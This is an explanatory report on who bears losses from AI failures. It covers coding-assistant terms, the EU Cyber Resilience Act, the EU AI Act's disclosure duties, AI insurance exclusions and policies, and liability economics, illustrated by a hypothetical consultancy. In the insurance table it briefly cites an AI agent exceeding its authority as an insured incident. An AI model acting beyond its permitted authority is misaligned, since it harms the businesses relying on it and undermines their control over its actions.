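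According to GitHub's list of customer terms, its Generative AI Services Terms now apply to direct Copilot licences, while the old Copilot terms apply to business licences bought directly before 5 March 2026. Under the old terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, customers "retain all responsibility" for their code, including any suggestions they use. Terms.Law's *Can a Copilot suggestion put GPL code into my proprietary project?* reads GitHub's contract as excluding liability for lost profits, lost data and consequential damages, and concludes that code review will protect a customer better than a legal claim.

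No well-known judgment holds the provider of a coding tool liable for a vulnerability in generated code. The best-known lawsuit over Copilot, *Doe v. GitHub*, concerns open-source licences, not security. Any settlement or arbitration would probably be private. A claimant would have to prove that the tool wrote the faulty line, which is difficult if programmers have edited the file since. Product liability law would not help Tarnholt or its client, because their losses are purely financial.

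### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make their software secure. It covers hardware and software that can connect, even indirectly, to a device or network. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that a company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if somebody else built it. Tarnholt is therefore the manufacturer of the program on its client's server. If Tarnholt had hosted the program itself and the client had only used it through a browser, the Act would generally not apply, unless the program supported another product that the Act covers.

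Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability they learn attackers are exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. These duties cover old products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. Failure to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

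Nobody has to report a flaw that attackers have not yet used. Tarnholt's reporting duty therefore begins only when it learns of the attack, nine months or more after delivery. Reporting does not by itself increase a company's liability, though the facts it reports may help the client's case.

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. It will cover products sold from that date and older ones substantially modified afterwards. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, design their products accordingly and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must also exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source ones. A package that an assistant recommends is such a component. The Act does not prescribe particular checks, but a company whose programmers install recommended packages without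 any checks will struggle to show due diligence.

It is less clear whether a few generated lines count as a third-party component or as Tarnholt's own code. Tarnholt must make the whole product secure either way, so the distinction matters more to other companies. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the component's maintainer, who can then fix it for everyone. The unsafe query has no maintainer, even though the same assistant may have written it for hundreds of other businesses. The Act does not clearly require Tarnholt to tell Anysphere about the flaw, and Tarnholt gains little by doing so voluntarily.

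### When finding flaws becomes cheap

Most of these flaws are detectable in principle. A competent security tester would find the unsafe query in Tarnholt's program within minutes. Whether Tarnholt should have found it depends on how much the search would have cost, and AI is quickly making such searches cheaper.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker will exploit such a flaw and cause a €300,000 loss. The expected loss is €3,000, so a €10,000 manual audit is not worth buying. A €200 AI scan that catches half of such flaws prevents €1,500 of expected loss. Under Learned Hand's formula, Tarnholt would be negligent to skip the scan but not the audit.

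Tarnholt also could not safely argue, at least in an American court, that few consultancies run such scans. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied them at the time.

The same reasoning applies to providers, whose precautions reach every customer at once. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with an added sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained about 16 points, with almost no loss of function. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. A provider could put such a sentence in its tool's standing instructions at almost no cost. If insecure code injured somebody, that person's lawyers could argue that the sentence was a safer design the provider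 should have used. They could also ask why Tarnholt had not typed it. But GPT-5.6 Sol still failed more than half of the tasks with the added sentence, so the code would still need to be checked afterwards.

AI tools now run such checks on a very large scale. Anthropic said in its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding vulnerabilities, that it had used its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which other software depends on. It also said that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Results like these will make it harder for a company to persuade a court that nobody could have found an ordinary flaw in its code.

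Somebody still has to check what the tools report. The security firm VulnCheck found more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger, and doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real. It cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, where only one of five reported findings was a confirmed vulnerability. Suppose Tarnholt's €200 scan also produced five reports, and an engineer spent three hours on each at €100 an hour. The scan would then cost €1,700 in total, more than the €1,500 it was worth, and the argument that Tarnholt was careless to skip it would fail. But curl has been examined unusually closely, so a scan of Tarnholt's code would probably find a higher proportion of real flaws.

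Repairs also seem to lag. Five months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger, across 113 projects. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some repairs may be missing from the ledger, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast a paid supplier can fix its own code.

The backlog does change the position of companies that build on open-source components. If Tarnholt's scan finds a flaw in a library and the maintainer has no fix ready, Tarnholt can no longer call the failure undetectable. It has to repair the library itself, replace it, or switch off the affected feature. If it does none of these and an attacker exploits the flaw, the scan report will be the client's best evidence against it.

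## What the EU AI Act makes suppliers tell those downstream

The EU AI Act assigns regulatory duties to the companies that supply and use AI, but it awards no compensation. A regulator can fine a provider that breaks it. The regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sends the fines that the European Commission's AI Office collects under its new powers to the EU budget. Anyone who has lost money must still sue under contract, product liability or negligence law.

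The Act matters to those lawsuits because deployers can detect some otherwise undetectable failures once the supplier tells them where the model tends to go wrong. They can then check those outputs first. A deployer that ignores this information becomes much easier to blame.

### What model providers owe integrators

Article 53 covers *general-purpose AI models*, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must give documentation to any company that intends to build the model into an AI system. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the documentation must give that company a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act.

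*Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, on ai-act-law.eu, lists the minimum information that suppliers must give integrators. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture and maximum input length, as well as the type and origin of its training data. It does not include an error rate. Providers of the most powerful models must document their evaluation results for the authorities, but not for integrators. An integrator that wants to know how often a model invents citations would have to argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without that figure.

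The European Commission's voluntary *Transparency Chapter of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives integrators a better way to ask for information. It includes a standard form that marks each item as meant for integrators, the AI Office or national authorities. Signatories promise to answer an integrator's requests for further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. An integrator that asks in writing about known patterns of error will have either an answer or a record of its request. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and Meta refused.

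The Act confusingly uses "provider" both for the company that trains a model and for the integrator that builds a system on it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) more helpfully separates foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Article 53 entitles only the integrator to the documentation, so Tarnholt, which buys a finished drafting assistant, has no right to see it. Providers of free and open-source models need not supply it unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

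### What comes with a high-risk system

Deployers learn much more about a *high-risk AI system*, one used for a purpose that the Act lists as needing special controls. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include CV-sorting software, credit scoring, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metric used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must also describe foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

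Providers' accuracy figures can make up for the small size of deployers' acceptance tests. A provider that has checked 100,000 credit decisions can measure an error rate of about 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, far more precisely than a bank could with a pilot of 300. But the bank still won't know which decisions are wrong, and the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

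In return, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

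Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that discriminates can therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anybody, but a purely financial loss does not count.

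Some deployers must also assess how an AI system could affect people's rights before they start using it. This applies mainly to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance tools. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

Reports from deployers can reveal a pattern that no single deployer could see. If the reports show that the system breaks the Act's requirements, the provider must correct it and inform its other deployers where applicable. But deployers can report only what they notice, so the failures hardest to detect will produce the fewest reports.

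### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all of a provider's duties, sometimes without realising it. Article 25(1), as amended, lists three ways this can happen (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*).

A bank that puts its own name on a credit-scoring tool already on the market becomes the tool's provider. The bank's contract can still leave the regulatory duties with the original provider.

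The bank also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the tool and the tool remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in its assessment and it either affects the tool's compliance with the Act or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the tool. Retraining the tool on the bank's own loans could qualify, unless the original provider had planned for customers to do so.

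The third way is to give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. This requires no technical skill, so it is the one a deployer is most likely to do by accident.

### A chatbot that scores job applicants

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply. Tarnholt advertises engineering jobs and receives applications from 300 men and 40 women. Its personnel manager pastes each CV into the company's general chatbot, asks for a score out of 100 and rejects everyone below 60. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers that using a general system in a high-risk field would likely change its intended purpose, which would make the deployer the provider. On this reading, Tarnholt has become the provider of a high-risk hiring tool, even though it wrote no code.

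The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but never a listed system that profiles people. Automatically scoring applicants for suitability almost certainly counts as profiling, which would rule out the exemption even if Tarnholt argued that the scores only help a human decide.

It must therefore manage the tool's risks, test its accuracy, write technical documentation, set up logs and human oversight, assess whether the tool complies, and register it in an EU database. The chatbot's provider has much of the information needed for this.

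Suppose the model marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which hurts women who have taken parental leave. In the first round, 30% of the men pass, but only 8 of the 40 women (20%) do. If women had the same 30% chance as men, about 12 would pass on average, but 8 or fewer would still pass about one time in nine, so Tarnholt cannot tell from its own results whether the tool is biased. The provider could soon find out by submitting thousands of CVs that are identical except for whether they include a gap.

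### What the 2026 amendments require

Under Article 25(2) of the EU AI Act, when another company takes over as provider of a specific AI system, the initial provider is no longer that system's provider but must cooperate with the new one. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended the article to spell out what this cooperation includes. Where relevant, the initial provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, inform the new provider of "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

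If the chatbot's provider knew that its model marked people down for career gaps, Article 25(2) would normally require it to tell Tarnholt. The provider would also have to give Tarnholt enough access to test for the problem, but it could still protect its trade secrets, so Tarnholt probably would not see the training data.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company whose products go into it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text expressly names AI models among those products, which the original did not. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, except those that supply general-purpose models.

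Regulators will be able to fine companies that break either paragraph. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is whichever is lower. The new provision on fines refers to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only sells data or runs a search service. Such a supplier may have a duty to make an agreement but face no fine under this provision for failing to make one.

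Some agreements will be nearly impossible to obtain. Schnurr gives the example of an AI agent that calls a web service while running. The service's owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system, and the agent's provider may have no practical way to negotiate with the owner.

The text also does not specify how much information is "necessary". The AI Office may publish model contract terms, but companies need not use them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which collects the legislators' reasons for the amendments, gives no reasons for the changes to Article 25, so courts will have little guidance on how much these duties require.

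### When the provider has ruled out high-risk use

Article 25(2) has an exception that could defeat much of its purpose. The initial provider does not have to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A usage policy is an obvious place to specify this.

Providers of general chatbots have a strong reason to use the exception. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes it. The guidelines show how regulators are likely to read the Act, though they will not bind courts even when final. The table applies the guidelines to four versions of the system that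 Tarnholt might have used.

| What the initial provider tells customers | Who provides the high-risk system? | What the initial provider owes Tarnholt |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot for any office task, with no limits on use | The initial provider | Instructions with accuracy figures, under Article 13 |
| A general chatbot, with high-risk uses excluded in the terms and all other material | Tarnholt | Nothing under Article 25(2) |
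| The same exclusion in the terms, but a CV-screening template on the website | Probably the initial provider | Probably instructions under Article 13 |
| A tool for summarising invoices, with no mention of other uses | Tarnholt | Documents, known failure modes and access for testing |

The new disclosure duty therefore helps Tarnholt least with general chatbots, where it needs help most. A general chatbot with no exclusion is already high-risk, so Tarnholt doesn't become its provider merely by using it for hiring. A chatbot with a clear exclusion falls under the exception. The duty mostly covers narrower tools whose providers never thought about high-risk use, and systems that were already high-risk before another company rebranded or modified them.

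Real usage policies can be harder to classify. In October 2025, OpenAI's policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions about employment "without human review". That sets a condition on hiring tools but does not ban them, so it only weakly supports the exception. If it counts as permission, the draft guidelines suggest that OpenAI could itself be the provider of a high-risk system. A provider that wants to rely on the exception would be safer with an outright ban that customers can understand, repeated in its marketing and documentation.

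Article 25(4) has no such exception, and Tarnholt could argue that the chatbot's provider must still make a written agreement. The provider would answer that a customer cannot create this duty by doing what the contract forbids. That answer is probably right, and the provider could also close the account.

If Tarnholt broke the chatbot provider's usage policy and a rejected applicant sued the provider, an indemnity like the one in Anthropic's terms could make Tarnholt pay for the provider's defence as well as its own.

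### When the duties begin

Model providers have had to supply the Article 53 documentation since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to do so for models already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

The rules for high-risk systems apply later, from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Articles 13, 25 and 26, including the 2026 amendments, follow this timetable. An employer that scores CVs with a chatbot does not yet take on a provider's duties, though discrimination law already applies.

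Legislators postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Older systems are exempt for longer. If a company lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, and public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, but the amended text does not settle this. Deployers that want accuracy figures for an older tool will have to negotiate for them.

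### Failures nobody has to disclose

Most of the failures in the preceding sections fall outside these duties. Tarnholt's technical reports are not a high-risk use, and a coding assistant usually isn't either. The Act lists as high-risk AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps a law firm write a brief, so a lawyer who filed invented cases had no right under the Act to know the tool's error rate. The insulin assistant, however, will be high-risk from August 2028 if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

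The duty to disclose failure modes also covers only those the provider knows about. Providers of high-risk systems must test them, but Article 25(2) does not require the initial provider to test its chatbot for hiring. If it never compared CVs with and without a career gap, it has nothing to disclose about how the chatbot treats such gaps. Colorado's new statute has the same weakness. Under both laws, a provider must disclose the problems it finds, so a competitor can avoid the duty by not looking. The access for testing partly makes up for this, because Tarnholt could then run the comparison itself, unless the exception applies.

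Regulators can get information that deployers cannot. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many happened and what the companies have changed since. Deployers have no general right to see the answers.

### What a breach is worth in court

A rejected applicant cannot claim damages from Tarnholt merely because it broke the AI Act, but she can complain to the regulator. Once the high-risk rules apply, Tarnholt must tell her that an AI system helped decide on her application, and she can ask the company to explain the system's role in the rejection.

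That explanation could help her sue under discrimination law. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can count among those facts. An employer that never tested its tool will have little evidence to offer in its defence. Tarnholt can therefore bear the loss from a failure that it could not detect and that its supplier had no duty to disclose.

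In a claim for physical injury, a court may presume that a product was defective if it did not meet the Act's safety rules. The insulin patient could use that presumption, but the applicant normally could not, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover the loss of a job opportunity.

A breach can also be evidence of negligence. A bank that ignored a warning about a credit-scoring tool will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. German law also allows a claim against anyone who negligently breaks a statute meant to protect people like the claimant, including for purely financial loss. A borrower wrongly refused a loan might argue that the rules on accuracy or human oversight are such a statute. No court has had to decide this, because the rules do not yet apply.

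Between companies, the written agreement under Article 25(4) may matter more than the fines. If a supplier promises in it to disclose known failure modes and conceals one, its customer can sue for breach of contract. But the Act does not stop the same contract from capping the supplier's liability at a year's fees.

### Who should have to comply

Smaller companies complain that the Act lets powerful suppliers pass on the work of complying with it. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief that collects criticisms of the Act, lists "transfer of liability" and responsibility gaps among the problems in AI supply chains. Under the usage-policy exception, for example, a supplier can rule out a use in one sentence. The customer must then either give up that use or take on every duty without the supplier's test results.

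In 2023, the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that would have made unfair terms unenforceable if a company imposed them on a small business or start-up in a contract to supply components for high-risk systems. The final text dropped that protection and kept only the voluntary model contract terms.

The argument on the other side is that whoever chooses the use should have the duties. The chatbot's provider did not decide to reject applicants below 60 and may never find out that Tarnholt did. Schnurr warns that uncertain or excessive duties could lead suppliers to withhold their products from high-risk fields, including medicine, where AI might do the most good. Schnurr also wants to stop the high-risk rules from turning into general requirements for every supplier of an AI component. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the research series, and all three have an interest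 in the answer, though Schnurr also calls information from suppliers vital for compliance.)

This is a good reason to make Tarnholt responsible for the hiring tool, but a weaker reason to let the provider withhold a failure it has already found. Testing a chatbot for every use a customer might invent would be expensive, but publishing a list of known failures costs little more for a million customers than for one. The exception could have freed providers from having to give access and help with compliance while still requiring them to publish that list.

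## Insurance for AI errors and the losses left uncovered

A deployer that cannot recover a loss from its supplier may still recover it from its own insurer. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered mistakes that a model contributed to on the same terms as any others. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers are now deciding how much of that risk to keep covering.

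### Which existing policies might pay

Tarnholt's best hope of recovering its €2 million is *professional indemnity* insurance, which Americans call professional liability or errors and omissions (E&O) cover. It pays when a client claims that professional work was negligent, normally regardless of whether the mistake began with an engineer or a machine. But some policies may exclude claims arising from reliance on another company's AI tool, according to the law firm Honigman's guide *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*.

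Timing can also defeat a claim over a hidden error. Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. Suppose Tarnholt writes its report in 2026, its insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal, and the client discovers the error and makes a claim in 2028. The 2028 policy applies, so Tarnholt has no cover, even though its 2026 policy covered such work.

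*General liability* insurance covers injuries and property damage. American policies also cover some other wrongs, such as copying someone's text in an advertisement. General liability insurance might protect the integrator that the insulin patient sues, but it does not cover a wrong figure that only costs a client money. Many American policies also exclude technology-related professional services.

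*Cyber* insurance covers data breaches and attacks on networks. It would help the client whose inspection reports were stolen through Tarnholt's insecure program. The client's insurer could pay the €300,000 and then claim it back from Tarnholt. An invented court case involves no break-in, so a cyber policy would probably not cover the resulting loss.

*Technology errors and omissions* insurance covers companies that supply technology. Tarnholt could buy it for the programs it sells, but a bank that only uses someone else's AI tool probably could not rely on it. Honigman warns that these policies often exclude losses from hallucinations and infringing outputs.

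According to the same guide, a supplier's indemnity is often a deployer's only source of recovery. That is too pessimistic for a consultancy whose professional indemnity policy has no AI exclusion, but about right for a retailer whose chatbot misquotes its refund terms. Chubb, a large insurer, points out that one AI incident may trigger several policies. This can help a deployer, or it can leave each insurer arguing that another should pay.

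### The new American exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording behind most American general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional AI exclusions that ISO introduced in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising wrongs "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for the advertising wrongs. CG 35 08 applies to a separate form of cover for finished products and completed work, and excludes injury and property damage.

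Verisk's general liability exclusion forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big "I", an association of American insurance agents. The operative clause of CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is a single sentence that does not distinguish between users who checked the output and users who did not.

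Suppose an American engineering firm sells a program that controls a press. Its staff wrote 5,000 lines and a coding assistant wrote 20, and an error in one of those 20 causes the press to crush a worker's hand. Under the CG 40 47 exclusion, the insurer could refuse the whole claim. But insurers normally have to prove that an exclusion applies, so the firm could keep its coverage because it is difficult to show who wrote the faulty line. The same difficulty would hurt the firm's claim against the coding assistant's maker. In July the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that there was still no leading case on how courts will read these exclusions.

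The ISO forms would not affect a loss like Tarnholt's, because general liability insurance never covered it. An exclusion that the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced in 2025 would affect such a loss, because it applies to any use of AI and to several lines of insurance, including errors and omissions. It also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that somebody else made with AI, so a firm could lose its cover for not noticing that a subcontractor used a chatbot.

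### How many policies contain an exclusion

Nobody has published a reliable count of generative AI exclusions. The most quoted figures come from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the company found 4,078 records of these exclusions in filings with state regulators up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were already in force. A year earlier there had been none.

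These are filings, which let an insurer use a form in a state. The insurer may then attach the form to every policy or to none. The headline of a later article, Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, blurs the difference between filing a form and attaching it to policies. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such forms a "back-pocket tool". Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know in July how many insurers were using them.

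The filings show that large insurers want the option to exclude AI claims. Rosanes lists Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and W.R. Berkley among those that had filed by April. About 40% of the exclusions filed early in the year were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a company's ordinary policy reaches its limit. A deployer could therefore be covered for a small AI claim but not for the upper part of a large one.

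Lam argues that without AI exclusions, some insurers would refuse to cover risky customers at all. McMullin expects many insurers to adopt the exclusions but thinks competition will restrain some of them, because a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to businesses that use it everywhere.

### Policies written for AI errors

A few insurers now sell the cover that others are removing. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes a policy for companies that build or use AI, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The German reinsurer Munich Re insured its first AI model in 2018, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its aiSure range of policies. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* reports that the insurer Mosaic sells a version of aiSure to AI providers. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy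 for small American firms that Cowbell launched in November.

| Policy | What triggers payment | Published limit | What the insurer examines first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | A third party's claim, including for financial loss from errors and hallucinations | Up to $25 million per insured and $5 million per model | Each system, in a technical review |
| Munich Re, aiSure | Poor performance by a model, or a lawsuit over discrimination or copyright, depending on the policy | Set case by case | Training data, updating, monitoring and past performance |
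| Mosaic, with aiSure | A model misses the accuracy its provider guaranteed to a customer | Up to €15 million | The particular model and the guarantee |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident", such as inaccurate output or an agent exceeding its authority | Not stated at launch | How the firm monitors its tools, what they may do, and what controls apply |

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard and independent audits, according to Fortune (2025). To get this cover, the voice-software company ElevenLabs had to put its agents through 5,835 tests, far more than Tarnholt could afford. Even if every test had been an ordinary task and the agents had passed them all, the true failure rate could still be about one in 1,950. AIUC's tests are deliberate attempts to make an agent fail, so they show more about its weaknesses than about its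 everyday error rate.

An insurer can cover AI errors if it knows roughly how often they occur and what they cost, even if it cannot tell which outputs are wrong. Munich Re sells copyright cover to users who, it says, cannot possibly check whether a generated image resembles a protected one in the training data. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the British insurer CFC also added express AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, after a similar move by its competitor Beazley.

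Insurance that pays only when accuracy falls below a guaranteed rate is less useful for rare disasters. Suppose Tarnholt's integrator offers an insured guarantee that 99% of its assistant's figures will be correct. If 40 out of 10,000 figures are wrong, the assistant is 99.6% accurate and the insurer pays nothing, even though one of the 40 was the corrosion limit error that cost €2 million. Errors also do not count towards the total until somebody finds them. Munich Re describes AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses. Tarnholt would do better with a liability policy like Armilla's, which can pay out on a single claim.

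Few companies seem to have either kind of insurance. Most have not bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk data to insurers (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Cowbell's policy is also "non-admitted", so state guarantee funds would generally not pay customers' claims if the insurer failed.

### One fault and thousands of claims

Fire insurance works because few houses burn on the same day, but many AI errors may happen at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

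Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of an AI error that costs €100,000. The expected cost is €10 million, or €1,000 per business. If the errors are independent, the insurer should receive about 100 claims a year, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$$

A premium of €1,300 brings in €13 million, enough for 130 claims. The insurer would run short in fewer than one year in 500.

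Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model and that half of the risk comes from faults they share. Each year, each business has a 0.5% chance of an error of its own, and there is a 0.5% chance that one fault hits them all. The expected cost is still about €10 million. In most years the insurer pays around 50 claims and makes a large profit, but in a year when the shared fault occurs, it owes €1 billion, about 77 times its premiums.

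Relying on past claims would also lead the insurer to set its price too low. The chance of ten years without a shared fault is $0.995^{10}$, or about 95%, so after ten years the insurer would probably estimate the expected cost at €500 per business, half the true figure. Even an insurer that knew the true figure would need access to nearly €1 billion more than it collects. If keeping that money available costs 5% a year, each business must pay about €4,900 for it, on top of its expected loss of €1,000.

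Real losses would be less uniform, because a model's error about corrosion limits would not affect a florist, and a provider may repair a model before most customers are affected. An insurer can also share the risk with reinsurers. But it cannot rely on customers using different providers to spread the risk, since the five models in Churilov's experiment invented 104 of the same package names. The similarity of foundation models is among the main difficulties in this market, according to notes on a Data Science Conversations podcast about Munich Re's AI cover. Armilla's cap of $5 million per model limits what one customer can claim, but the insurer still has to track how many customers depend on the same model.

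### What an integrator's indemnity is worth

Shared faults can also leave an integrator unable to pay the indemnities that deployers negotiate. Suppose Tarnholt's integrator agrees to an uncapped indemnity for wrong output but has only €400,000 to pay claims. The table shows what Tarnholt would receive towards its €2 million loss, ignoring legal costs and assuming that customers with the same loss share the money equally.

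| Integrator's insurance | Only Tarnholt claims | Ten customers claim €2 million each |
|---|---|---|
| None | €400,000 | €40,000 |
| €5 million policy that covers the claims | €2 million | €540,000 |
| €5 million policy with an AI exclusion | €400,000 | €40,000 |

A promise capped at €1 million but backed by valid insurance would be worth more to Tarnholt than this unlimited, uninsured one. The certificate for the integrator's €5 million policy may not show the exclusion, so Honigman advises customers to confirm that the policy covers hallucinations, infringement and bias. Some customers ask the supplier to add them to its policy as an "additional insured", but this does not protect them against risks the policy excludes.

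The indemnity may itself fall outside the policy. Liability insurers often refuse to cover obligations that a company has only because it accepted them in a contract. If the integrator was careless, it might have been liable anyway, and its insurer may pay. If nobody could have found the fault, the integrator may owe the money purely because of its promise. An indemnity that does not depend on fault is the most useful kind for undetectable failures, and also the kind an ordinary policy is least likely to fund. Armilla suggests that suppliers ask their brokers in writing whether this exclusion leaves their customer indemnities uninsured. (It sells an alternative, but the question is a good one.)

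### What companies tell investors

A deployer or insurer judging a company's exposure to AI failures might start with its annual report, because companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must warn investors about material risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares those warnings with 1,901 AI incidents. These are the incidents, out of 9,001 in three public databases, that involved a company with filings both before and after the event. A language model classified the incidents and the warnings, and it agreed closely with a human on samples of 100 of each.

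The researchers used the EU AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer, and one company could be both. They did not count a company that only supplied a model inside someone else's system as a provider. Including these upstream suppliers in a separate check added only 53 incidents and barely changed the results. However, the sample leaves out private companies, so this does not mean that upstream models seldom cause trouble. OpenAI, which did not file with the SEC, appeared in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

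In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the type of risk more often for system failures, which include false information and security weaknesses, doing so in 67% of cases. They almost never disclosed harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents where they only deployed the system, compared with 38% where they both provided and deployed it and 58% where they provided it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI. The gap may also reflect which companies are in the sample, since Tesla had disclosed the risk before 93% of its incidents and Meta before 41%.

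Even the higher figures overstate how much companies disclosed, because a sentence as general as "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as a disclosure. The study also doesn't measure who paid for the harm or whether an insurer covered it. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and the databases depend largely on press coverage, so the databases are a poor basis for pricing insurance against hidden failures.

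## Which division of liability gets hidden failures found

A company that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to look for it, if looking is possible and costs less than the failure. Economists who study accidents ask which liability rule gives that reason to the company best able to act on it.

### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of precautions, insurance and the courts. If either of two parties could have prevented an accident, the one who could have done so more cheaply should bear the loss. Lawyers call that party the *cheapest cost avoider*. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that the parties would reach the same result themselves if bargaining cost nothing. Courts have to assign the loss because people can rarely bargain before an accident.

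For copied code, the provider is the cheapest cost avoider by a wide margin. For an invented court case, it is probably the lawyer.

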